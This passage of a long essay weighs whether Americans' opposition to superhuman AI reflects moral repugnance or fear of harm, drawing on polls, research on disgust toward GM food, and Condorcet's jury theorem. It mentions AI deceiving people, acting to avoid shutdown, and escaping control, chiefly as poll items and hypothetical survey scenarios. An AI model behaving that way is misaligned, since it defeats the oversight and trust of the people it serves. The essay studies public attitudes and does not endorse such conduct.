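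A poll's definition of superhuman AI can also affect the answers. Most people have never had to form a view on the subject, so pollsters have to explain it, and whatever they mention will be fresh in respondents' minds. Respondents may think of a coup if they have just read about systems that outmaneuver human organizations, or of a parent's cancer if they have just read about scientific discoveries. Bryson Gillette's long 2025 definition mentioned both, and 64% of respondents were opposed. Its short 2026 definition mentioned research, strategy and persuasion, and 58% were opposed. The questions also differed in other ways, but the similar results give some reason to think that the details of the definition did not create the opposition.

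The 2025 survey gives mixed evidence on whether people who know more about AI are more opposed to superhuman AI. Among those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never arrive, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But the test covered whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so high scorers were more likely to have heard about AI's dangers and could be expected to be warier. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less opposed, as were people who used AI every day, and none of these groups is a neutral panel of experts.

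### The dispute over Blue Rose Research

In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, 69% of Americans thought AI becoming more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people, while 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. The report draws on online surveys of several thousand people each.

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, attacks the report as a Democratic Party messaging document. ITIF points out that the report ends by measuring which videos about AI most increase support for Democrats, and that one sample script claims AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure for which ITIF finds no credible basis. It also objects to questions that force a choice between helping workers at the expense of tech companies' profits and helping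 tech companies at the expense of jobs. This is a fair complaint, because someone who thinks new technology makes workers richer in the long run has no answer to pick.

These faults barely affect the question about superhuman AI, which offered "mostly beneficial" and "mostly harmful" on equal terms. ITIF says Blue Rose primed its respondents with talk of an economy rigged for the elite. But in December 2025 Blue Rose asked whether things were rigged, and it asked about AI in separate surveys the following year. The line about using technology to "further stack the deck" is the report's commentary, not part of a question.

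ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of leading with the 69% and burying a more balanced finding, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% are pessimistic. But both results appear on the same slide, under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF dismisses the 69% as an answer to a "science-fiction hypothetical" and treats the 44% as actual public sentiment. Any question about superhuman AI is hypothetical until somebody builds one, as questions about human cloning were in 1997.

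The same slide shows that ITIF's preferred figure depends on how the question is worded. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. People may have taken the question about AI's future development to be partly about whether the technology would improve. Someone who expects AI to become highly capable and harm society could therefore be optimistic about its development but pessimistic about its impact.

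The 69% figure has a different weakness as evidence for an argument like Kass's. It measures predictions of harm rather than moral judgments.

### How widespread the unease is

Kass stressed that very different kinds of people recoiled from cloning. Unease about advanced AI also crosses party lines in the United States, though how evenly depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. The Sanders–Casar bill, which two progressives proposed, had the support of 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The parties differ more over how fast AI should develop. About three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the *Politico* poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted the pause,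 compared with 44% of Trump voters.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. The results for age conflict. In the same survey, concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over, but AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The AI Policy Institute asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while AP-NORC asked about speed. Young people might be excited about AI and still want it to arrive more slowly, particularly if they are looking for a first job.

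Unease is therefore common in nearly every large group of Americans, but only a minority want superhuman AI never to be built. In the 2025 survey, 67% thought someone would develop it, so at least 31% both expected it and wanted it delayed or forbidden.

These polls surveyed only Americans, but Kass appealed to the repugnances of humankind. Some of the answers probably depend on American circumstances, such as distrust of the country's own technology companies or a wish to stay ahead of China. Chinese respondents would understand a choice between caution and beating China differently, and a question about what Congress should do would mean little to British respondents. To compare Americans with British or Chinese people, pollsters would have to give everyone the same definition and alternatives, because American support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when only the alternative changed.

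## Whether the unease is moral repugnance or fear of harm

The polls do not show how many of the Americans who would never allow superhuman AI are afraid of it and how many think creating it is wrong in itself. Only the second group's objection would be the kind of evidence Kass's argument relies on.

Psychologists have argued for years about how to distinguish moral repugnance from fear of harm in opposition to genetically modified (GM) food. Some of them have since applied the same test to AI.

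### The dispute over GM food

Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked 859 American adults whether they agreed with several statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. Among people who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of these opponents agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The opposition of this 71% was consequence-insensitive, meaning they said they would oppose genetic engineering even if it proved safe and beneficial.

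Scott et al. also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 9, their disgust at scenarios in which people ate GM food, such as a woman eating tomatoes with inserted genes that keep them fresh for longer. Consequence-insensitive opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Anger did not distinguish the two groups of opponents once the analysis controlled for disgust. In a later survey, reported in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) found that 81% of opponents in the United States were consequence-insensitive, compared with 87% in Germany and 93% in France.

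Kass would welcome these results, since they describe people who feel disgust and refuse trade-offs. But someone can refuse trade-offs and still be objecting to a harm, such as the death of dolphins. When Scott et al. used the same statements to ask about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, 72% of people gave the consequence-insensitive answer, compared with 46% for genetic engineering.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, go further and doubt that the opponents of GM food meant what they said. They ask readers whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Almost anyone would say yes, but only because they can't imagine any benefits and are thinking of the harm to children. Gray and Schein suspect that opponents of GM food, when asked about a safe and useful food, are likewise thinking of the food in the shops, which they believe causes cancer.

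They support this with the original survey's data. Among consequence-insensitive opponents, those who saw greater risks in GM food wanted much stricter rules (a standardized coefficient of 0.56), while disgust had almost no separate link with how strict they wanted the rules to be (0.08). The link with perceived risk was weaker among the other opponents (0.41), who were supposed to care more about consequences.

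This doesn't prove that the opponents would drop their objection if the risk disappeared. Someone who thinks burglary is wrong in itself may still want longer sentences for more dangerous burglars. Disgust might also cause the belief in risk, since someone who finds a tomato revolting will more readily believe that it causes cancer. Scott et al. point out that people tend to judge risks by their feelings, especially when they know little about the subject. But Gray and Schein are probably right that many opponents never accepted the assumption of safety, just as the students who condemned Julie and Mark never accepted that the siblings would come to no harm.

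Gray and Schein also looked for a pamphlet, book or website that condemned GM food while admitting its benefits, and could not find one. Some critics of AI do condemn it while admitting its benefits. Keiper and Schulman, for example, argued against machines that would be wiser and kinder than people. So some people do raise the kind of objection that Kass's argument depends on, but a few essayists don't show that it is common.

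It is also hard to know how firmly people hold a view they call unconditional. As Scott et al. note, many packaged foods in the United States contain GM corn or soybeans, so many opponents probably eat them regularly, perhaps without knowing it. In a pilot study, 35% of people who answered before rating ten arguments for GM food were consequence-insensitive opponents, compared with 29% of those who answered afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. But a later conference presentation, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), concluded that such opposition does respond to arguments that address the moral objection itself. People who say nothing would change their minds are telling us how strongly they feel, but they may be wrong about how they would respond to an attempt to persuade them.

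### Disgusted or creeped out

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, questioned whether the feeling behind this opposition was disgust. In their study, 130 University of Pennsylvania students rated seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog poop or standing close to someone with body odor. In one session they rated how "disgusting" each event was. In another, three weeks earlier or later, they rated more specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Afterward, they said how far they agreed with restricting GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research regardless of the benefits and risks.

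Students who had called the events more disgusting were more opposed to GM food (a correlation of 0.25). Feeling creeped out predicted opposition equally well (0.25), but nausea, gagging and loss of appetite together had almost no link with it (0.03). The pattern was nearly identical for the three technologies combined. Royzman and colleagues concluded that people use "disgusting" for almost anything they dislike, and the important feeling was a kind of fear. When they asked 42 of the students what "creeped out" meant, the students mostly associated it with nervousness about a possible threat.

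Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that disgust is a defense against infection in general, so it need not involve the mouth or stomach. They also had more direct evidence from 1,559 Americans, Germans and French people, who chose faces to match their own reactions to descriptions of someone eating a GM apple and someone eating GM salmon. For the salmon, 31% chose a disgusted face and 20% a frightened one. For the apple, 23% chose a disgusted face and 19% a frightened one, while well over half chose an angry or neutral face. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, answered that the main feelings about GM food are worry and suspicion, and that real disgust hardly occurs.

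Kass's position does not depend on nausea, because he was writing about horror at a violation and never said that it had to turn the stomach. The finding about creepiness is a more serious problem for him. A woman who hears footsteps behind her at night may be unable to say what is wrong, and no argument will make her comfortable, but she will relax when she turns round and recognizes her neighbor. Her feeling is as hard to put into words as Kass's repugnance, yet it is a response to possible danger. Superhuman AI seems likely to cause the same feeling, since it would be extremely capable and hard to predict.

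In this study, however, students' concern for moral purity predicted their opposition to the three technologies (a correlation of 0.46) better than their feelings about dog poop did. Their purity scores had no significant link with nausea. Some opposition that doesn't depend on consequences may therefore express a moral conviction that involves neither physical disgust nor fear. But the correlations are modest and come from one group of students, so they don't show how much of the opposition is of this kind.

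Purity also seems to matter for a technology closer to superhuman AI. In a 2018 study of mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who valued purity and people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more. People familiar with science fiction approved of it more. This is probably the closest that research on disgust has come to artificial minds, but uploading starts with a human being, whose body may not survive it. People who condemn it may be objecting to what happens to that person, an objection that would not apply to building a superhuman AI from scratch.

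### Moral opposition to today's AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of four studies by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Yoel Inbar and others, applies the test from the GM food surveys to AI. In the first study, the researchers analyzed moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about GM organisms and vaccines, and it surged after the launch of products such as ChatGPT. Headlines are better evidence of what editors think will attract readers than of what readers feel, so the surveys that followed are more useful here.

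The second and third studies asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, 6% to 44% opposed it outright. Most opponents said that their view would not change if the use proved beneficial, that the amount of it made no difference, and that it would be wrong even where everybody accepted it. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses it covered: AI art, AI companions and legal AI.

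A majority of the opponents can still be a small share of the public. If between half and all of the opponents of the least popular use were consequence-insensitive, they would make up between 22% and 44% of Americans. For the use that only 6% opposed, they could not be more than 6%. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's supervisor, stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority "despite how loud they are" in his introduction to a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*

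People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to others, so consistently that a single underlying score described their answers better than separate scores for each use. The researchers call this a generalized moral sentiment, and it could be one, but the single score shows only that the answers have something in common. Someone who distrusts technology companies, or who thinks AI constantly makes mistakes, would also object to AI in art, law and friendship. The common element may not be specific to AI, since opposition to GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research also fitted a single score in the study by Royzman and colleagues. If the people who moralize AI would moralize most new technologies, their objection is weaker evidence about AI in particular.

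People do distinguish between uses of AI when they have enough of them to compare. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) listed 100 uses and had 589 Americans each judge 12 of them. The average ratings ran from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and the researchers could predict them very accurately from how often people called a use risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. These differences between uses are compatible with a single score for each person, just as some exam questions can be harder for every pupil while some pupils do better on every question.

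The five qualities suggest that people feel both moral repugnance and fear of harm at once. Risk and benefit are about consequences, but a use can seem dishonest or unnatural without hurting anyone. "Unnatural" is the closest to Kass's idea of repugnance, though it is hard to know what people meant by it. Some may have meant that the use violated an order they valued, and others that it felt creepy.

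In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, even opponents who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. The researchers think the moral feeling came first and people used the practical reasons to justify it. But if a man says he opposes AI lawyers because they invent court cases, and also that no benefit could change his mind, it isn't obvious which statement to discount. He may be making excuses for a feeling, or he may really object to invented cases and have exaggerated when he said nothing would change his mind. To find out, someone would have to offer him an AI lawyer he believed never invented anything.

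The fourth study tested whether moral attitudes affect what people do. Participants returned 75 to 573 days after the earlier surveys for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. For each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization, they used AI 42% less.

This is the study's strongest result. The attitude lasted longer than the month Ruth waited before someone asked her again, and people gave something up to act on it. But practical opponents would have behaved much the same. Someone who expects AI to grade badly will avoid it even if the experimenters have arranged for it to help her, unless she knows about the arrangement and believes it will work. The task was also about using AI, whereas Kass's argument would support a ban on creating it. Many vegetarians refuse meat but don't think raising cattle should be banned.

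The uses in these surveys were also far from superhuman AI. A painter may object to AI art because companies trained their models on her pictures without paying her. A widower may object to an AI companion because its affection is fake, and a defendant may object to an AI judge because nobody would answer for its mistakes. All three could say that no benefit would change their minds without saying anything about whether people should create a mind that surpasses their own.

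### Futures in which AI goes well

In late 2026, Blue Rose Research took a more direct approach by asking just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success, in which no catastrophe happens. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes the results as a rejection of "AI gone right". In the survey, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 65% opposed a world without work.

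If she is correct, the unease is much closer to what Kass needed than it appeared from the earlier polls, because people would be objecting to superhuman AI that had not hurt them. But that depends heavily on whether they believed the assumption of success. Another poll that autumn had found that 61% of voters expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. People who expect this don't change their minds because a pollster describes a pleasant future, and they may reject a world run by superintelligent AI because they expect it to become unpleasant.

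One of Blue Rose's questions asked whether people would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 58% said they would. The question did not depend on success, so anyone who fears a catastrophe had a reason to push the button, and the figure can't separate fear from moral objection.

The difference between the 59% and the 45% is more informative. At least 14% of people rejected a world run by superintelligent AI without saying that no superintelligent agents should exist. They opposed being ruled, which may well be a moral objection, since someone can take away a person's control over her life without making her life any worse. Suppose a court puts a competent woman under the guardianship of her sensible nephew, who pays her bills on time and invests her savings better than she did. The court has still wronged her by giving him control, though his existence does her no wrong. As with Goertzel's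 AI nanny, a person can reject the rule of a superhuman AI without objecting to its existence.

The 45% are therefore the respondents most likely to think that creating superhuman AI is wrong in itself. They are a larger share than the 30% who told the Future of Life Institute's pollsters in 2025 that nobody should ever develop it, but the questions were worded differently. An "agent" is something that acts, so some of the 45% may only want superintelligent AI to answer questions and leave the acting to people. Others may think, as many of the 30% probably did, that nobody could control such agents.

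Teslo's own explanation combines an appeal to instinct with a warning of harm. She thinks most people sense "instinctively" that these futures would slowly erode human control and take away the leverage people have through their work, even if they have no formal concept for this. Some researchers call the process gradual disempowerment. Kass also thought that people could sense a violation before they could explain it. But on Teslo's account, people sense that they would lose power, and people who lose power often end up badly treated. This is a forecast that could be correct or incorrect. Like Kingsnorth, Teslo also complains that people have had no say in the change.

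The loss of work raises a similar question. An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports strong support for the idea that jobs provide dignity and purpose. Even among the groups most open to such a world, younger people and those who hadn't voted, fewer than 30% thought it would be good to be free to pursue their interests. So people weren't thinking only of their wages, and a monthly payment from the government would not remove their objection.

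But losing dignity and purpose still harms a person, even if she loses no money. People also thought the government could do something about it, since more of them preferred a job guarantee to a universal basic income. And when Blue Rose asked who should own the robots and AI systems, the most popular answer was that every citizen should have an equal share. People who thought it wrong to build the machines would be unlikely to ask for a share in them, just as an abolitionist would not have wanted the slaves divided equally. Most of these people seem to have worried about who would benefit from the machines and what would happen to everyone else.

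### The reasons people give

The 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate possible reasons for not developing superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette reports that 66% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason, and 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control. The figure was 65% for each of two other reasons, the concentration of power in whoever created the technology and the replacement of human decision-making. The lowest figure was 61%, for the transformation of human society and values.

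These are mostly fears of harm, but people could only rate the reasons on the list. The list didn't include a statement that making a mind superior to our own would be wrong even if all went well, so we can't tell from the results how many people would have agreed with one. The transformation of society and values comes closest, but someone could object to that either on principle or because they expect society to get worse.

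It is odd that the ratings were so similar, because the end of the human species would be a far stronger objection than a change in its values. Either people did not think hard about the differences, or a general dislike of superhuman AI made every reason against it look good. The gap was wider among people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do, 79% of whom thought extinction was a good reason and 66% of whom thought changed values were. Among low scorers, the figures were 48% and 50%. So the people who knew most about AI put danger first most clearly, as we would expect if their opposition came from fear of harm.

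The question may also have confused some of the 23% who rated extinction as a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. They may have chosen "very bad" to mean that extinction itself would be very bad. Others may consider extinction too unlikely to matter.

Most respondents also saw good reasons to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-seven percent of respondents thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason, so at least a third accepted both that reason and the danger of extinction. Someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself can admit that it has benefits, as Kass would admit that cloning might help an infertile couple. But people who see strong reasons on both sides sound more like they are weighing a risk than recognizing a moral violation.

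When Ruth's feeling was tested against the main ethical theories, they gave the most support to the claim that nobody should create a mind in order to own it. This objection seems to be less common among the public than a philosopher might expect. In Blue Rose's late-2026 survey, 72% of people opposed legal rights for AI. Eriksson and colleagues found that people consider it very acceptable to thank an AI assistant, but also accept shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing. Respondents may not believe the AI's claim, and someone who wants no artificial minds at all might oppose rights for them for that reason. Even so, few of these people seem to worry that the machine would be the victim. If the public's unease does express a moral truth, it is probably not the one philosophers could most easily argue for.

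### A question that would separate the two motives

A good survey would need to measure both motives in the same people, and research on military AI comes close. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and measured whether they rejected, on principle, letting machines make life-and-death decisions. People who held this principle were less willing to accept weapons that kill without human control, but the principle had little connection with their views on military AI in general. So people can morally object to one use of AI without extending the objection to others, which is some reason to doubt that objections to AI art or AI companions reveal much about superhuman AI.

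Jungherr and colleagues were also surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some regard it as a strategic necessity. If so, fear does not always lead to opposition. Someone terrified of superhuman AI may want their own country to build it first, and a poll that counted only opponents would leave out such people.

For superhuman AI, the survey question should describe a success that has already happened, because people easily doubt a promise. It might read: "Twenty years ago, engineers built a machine that is better than people at nearly every intellectual task. It has never harmed anyone or refused an order, and any government can switch it off. People still make all the important decisions, and there is plenty of work. The machine has found cures for several cancers. Was it wrong to build it?"

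A randomly chosen half of the sample would instead read that the machine had twice escaped control and that hundreds of people had died. If the opposition comes from fear, far fewer people should say "wrong" about the safe machine than about the dangerous one. A third group could read about a safe machine that was only as clever as a person, to test whether being surpassed was what troubled people.

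Everyone who read about the safe machine would then rate how believable they found the story, from 0 to 100, and say whether they thought the machine had done more good than harm. The people who matter for Kass's argument are those who believed the story, agreed that the machine had done more good, and still said that building it was wrong. Finally, an interviewer could ask them whether they would have stopped the engineers if that had meant losing the cures. Suppose 60% of people condemned the dangerous machine. If 3% condemned the safe one and gave all these answers, the unease would be almost entirely fear of harm. If 25% did, a large minority would have an objection that making the machine safe would not remove, and it would be worth asking whether they were right.

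## Whether many people's agreement adds weight

Suppose many people surveyed about a safe superhuman machine still thought that building it had been wrong. Kass would have given weight to how many people agreed, because he appealed to widespread repugnance and not just to his own. But whether a thousand people's feelings are better evidence than one person's depends on how the thousand came to feel that way.

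### When a crowd judges better than its members

The best argument for giving weight to many people's agreement comes from a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem's two conditions. Each person must be more likely to be right than wrong, with the same probability for everyone, and they must err independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows and approaches certainty.

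If 101 people are each right 55% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such people, it is right more than 99% of the time. But if each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure. And if one person who is right 55% of the time decides first and the other 100 copy her, the majority is also right 55% of the time.

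In *Consensus Gentium*, Thomas Kelly (2011; not the Daniel Kelly who wrote about disgust) asks whether widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists, and discusses how copying affects the weight of agreement. If ten people work out a difficult sum separately and all get 138, the answer is very probably 138. But Kelly points out that if nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the tenth person's answer.

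He also quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that a widely held opinion deserves some presumption of truth until someone names another "real or possible cause" for its popularity. This resembles Kass's burden of argument but is much easier to meet, because a possible cause is enough. Thomas Kelly agrees that a plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence even before anyone has shown it is true. On that view, a critic of the unease about AI doesn't have to prove that films caused it, though a defender can respond by trying to show that they probably didn't.

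People can also make the same mistakes without copying one another. Jurors who vote in secret, for example, may all have believed the same lying witness. Suppose the evidence people share about some question has a 70% chance of pointing them the right way. If it does, each person is right 60% of the time, and if it misleads them, each is right only 40% of the time. One person is then right 54% of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 69% of the time. But even a majority of a hundred million can't do better than 70%, because there is a 30% chance that the evidence they share is misleading. A pollster who doubled her sample would learn more precisely what people think but almost nothing more about whether they are right.

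### How independent the unease is

Most people who picture a superhuman machine have seen some of the same films and follow some of the same news, even when they vote differently. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute lists Fox, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* among the outlets that covered it. A Republican who watches Fox and a Democrat who reads the *Post* might both have become uneasy because of that sentence, even if they never discussed AI with each other.

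The people building AI have been another common source. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. People pay attention when developers say their own product might kill everyone. The warning may well be right, and the developers are in a good position to know. But if a hundred million people are uneasy because of the warning, their unease adds no further evidence. The warning is also about danger, so people who repeat it are not reporting that creating a safe machine would be wrong.

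A shared evolved psychology can also cause people to agree, and unlike television, nobody can avoid it. Kass might think inborn repugnance is the wisest kind because no corrupt culture taught it. Thomas Kelly gives a reason to think the opposite. He compares a world in which everyone is born believing in God with one in which everyone comes to believe through experience. Other things being equal, he thinks people in the second world have better evidence, because in the first, evolution might have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Similarly, people whose ancestors survived by being wary of strong, unpredictable creatures would probably find a superhuman machine creepy even if there were nothing wrong with making one.

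None of this means that the public's agreement counts as only one person's judgment. Someone who got her unease from a film can drop it later, so if she has thought about it since and kept it, her judgment adds some weight. Thomas Kelly makes this point about religious belief, though he adds that it depends on how reflective believers are. Keeping a belief without thinking about it doesn't confirm it, just as a schoolboy doesn't confirm a copied answer by handing it in at the end of an exam. Daily users of AI are about as worried as everyone else, so their worry has at least survived some experience. But that experience is with chatbots, which give them little chance to test a feeling about superhuman minds.

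### How competent the crowd is

Independence would not help if people were more often wrong than right about this sort of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's competence depends on which kind of question we have in mind. Most people are probably reliable about whether to return a lost wallet, but they have been much less reliable about unfamiliar kinds of people and relationships. When only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, polling more of them would just have made the majority's mistaken view look more certain.

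It isn't clear which of these questions the creation of superhuman AI resembles. It involves power, promises and consent, which people deal with every day, but also a kind of mind that nobody has met. Any estimate of how often people are right about such things is a guess. By the theorem, if each person is right 55% of the time, the majority has an 84% chance of being right, but at 45% the chance falls to 16%.

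Condorcet's theorem could also count against Kass's defenders. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, only 30% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If each person is more likely than not to be right, we should side with the other 70%. The survey question was about what companies should be allowed to do, so the answers don't really show whether people think creating a safe machine would be wrong. But if a quarter of people condemned the safe machine in a survey on that question, a defender couldn't use Condorcet's theorem to support that minority's view.

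A defender could still learn something from a minority's condemnation. Suppose 30% of people would condemn the safe machine if building it were wrong, and only 10% would if it weren't. If 30% did condemn it, that would be good evidence that building it was wrong, even though most people hadn't noticed. But to use this argument, a defender needs to know how many people would condemn a harmless machine, and that figure is still missing.

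The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Some people doubt that moral questions have such answers. But that doubt would also damage Kass's argument, because there would be no violation for repugnance to reveal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem doesn't require moral facts to exist apart from human beings. A standard that a society had constructed before the vote would be enough.

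### Agreement across party, religion and country

A defender's best answer is that very different people share the unease. Any one bias should affect some groups more than others, so if conservatives and progressives, believers and atheists, and people in many countries all object, perhaps they have noticed the same thing.

The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence are the most striking example. They include the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and reports more than 50,000 signatures.

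50,000 signatures are much weaker evidence, though, than 50,000 separate judgments. One organization wrote the sentence, and only people who agreed with it signed. According to the accompanying text, the aim is "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. That aim makes sense in politics, because people speak up more readily when they know others agree, but such knowledge works against the independent judgment that Condorcet's theorem requires.

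The signers also mostly agree about danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in Hardin's announcement that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry objects to a power that nobody could understand or control. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, comes closer to Kass when he calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", though he also complains there that nobody knows how to control them. The breadth of the coalition is therefore fairly good evidence that the danger is worth taking seriously, but only weak evidence for other conclusions.

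*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports on a survey about AI that could have experiences of its own. Among the American public, more religious people were more supportive of bans on such systems, but among AI researchers, the more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage their development. If religious people were better at sensing that artificial minds are a violation, we would expect religious researchers to sense it too. Perhaps they had talked themselves out of it, or perhaps religious people who sense it seldom become AI researchers.

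*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research, reports that people in countries with high "uncertainty avoidance" (discomfort with unpredictable situations), such as Poland, France and Italy, are more likely to demand strict oversight of AI. If this discomfort explains much of the difference between countries, then people's unease about AI partly reflects how they feel about unpredictable things in general. The review also describes an American study in which people who thought ChatGPT was more sentient had more favorable attitudes toward AI. We would expect the opposite if people recoiled from artificial minds as such, although people who already like AI may be quicker to see a mind in it.

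These studies concern existing AI or AI with feelings, so they can't show whether people around the world agree about superhuman AI. Even if people did agree, agreement across groups would rule out only the causes that differ between groups. For example, people everywhere see the moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, though its size doesn't change, and surveying more groups wouldn't reveal the error.

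One possible bias is especially hard to remove because everyone polled is human, and a superior mind could end humans' position as the cleverest beings on Earth. Similarly, if a town asked its taxi drivers whether to license more taxis, it would learn little from finding that Catholic and Protestant drivers agreed. The drivers might be right that the streets were too crowded, but their agreement would be a poor reason to think so.

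### Whether specialists judge better

AI specialists are much less uneasy than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups using surveys from 2024. As eWeek reports, 51% of 5,410 American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of 1,013 AI experts. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents to a survey for the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Most of the public supported a similar pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey later that year.

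Specialists' opinions should count for more on what a machine can do and whether engineers can control it. An engineer can correct someone who fears a chatbot because she thinks it can read her thoughts. But engineers have no special training in whether it would be wrong to create a superhuman mind that people could control. Butchers know far more than their customers about how animals die, and some of that knowledge bears on whether it is wrong to kill them, but we wouldn't settle the moral question by asking only butchers.

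One reason is that butchers make their living from meat, just as AI developers' salaries and reputations depend on their work. Another is selection. Suppose that 1,000 talented students are evenly divided over whether building superhuman AI is wrong. If 10% of those who think it is wrong and 60% of the others join AI companies, the companies will employ 50 people who object and 300 who don't. A survey of the companies would then show that 86% of their staff don't object, even though the students were evenly divided and none of them changed their mind.

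The experts' calm may be no more independent than the public's unease, because people who work together influence one another too. Teslo describes the builders of the most advanced AI as a small and very homogeneous group. She quotes Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and agrees that people should be angry with him. "We live in a bubble," he says. "I won't meet those people."

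We should take a developer's doubts more seriously than a developer's confidence, because selection and self-interest both favor confidence. An engineer who gives up a large salary because he has come to think the work is wrong has gone against his own interest and his friends' opinion. He might still be mistaken, but neither money nor his friends' influence explains his view.

The public has stakes too. A translator who expects AI to take her job isn't neutral. But the public's interests are more varied than the developers', since the same machine may threaten the translator's job and lead to a treatment for her neighbor. Ordinary people also know things that developers may not, such as what it is like to lose a trade at fifty. Thomas Kelly gives an example of why such knowledge should count. Someone who has seen ten marbles drawn from an urn can estimate its contents better than someone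 who has seen six other draws, but she should still adjust her estimate when she hears his.

He also points out that contestants on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* did much better by polling the studio audience than by phoning the friend they thought most likely to know. In Condorcet's model, the majority vote of 101 independent people who are each right 55% of the time is more reliable than an expert who is right 80% of the time. But the audience members answered without consulting one another, and those who didn't know presumably scattered their guesses. If a common feeling pushes everyone who doesn't know toward the same answer, their mistakes no longer cancel out. In the example where shared influences mislead people 30% of the time, the crowd is never right more than 70% of the time, so the same expert does better.

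Moral philosophers are probably better than most people at noticing a bad argument, but they disagree about the basic theories, and there is no independent way to check which of them has been right most often. So neither group has a strong claim to settle the moral question for everyone else. Members of the public don't seem eager to settle it either. When the Future of Life Institute asked them who should determine the path of advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first and national government agencies a close second.

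### The right to be asked

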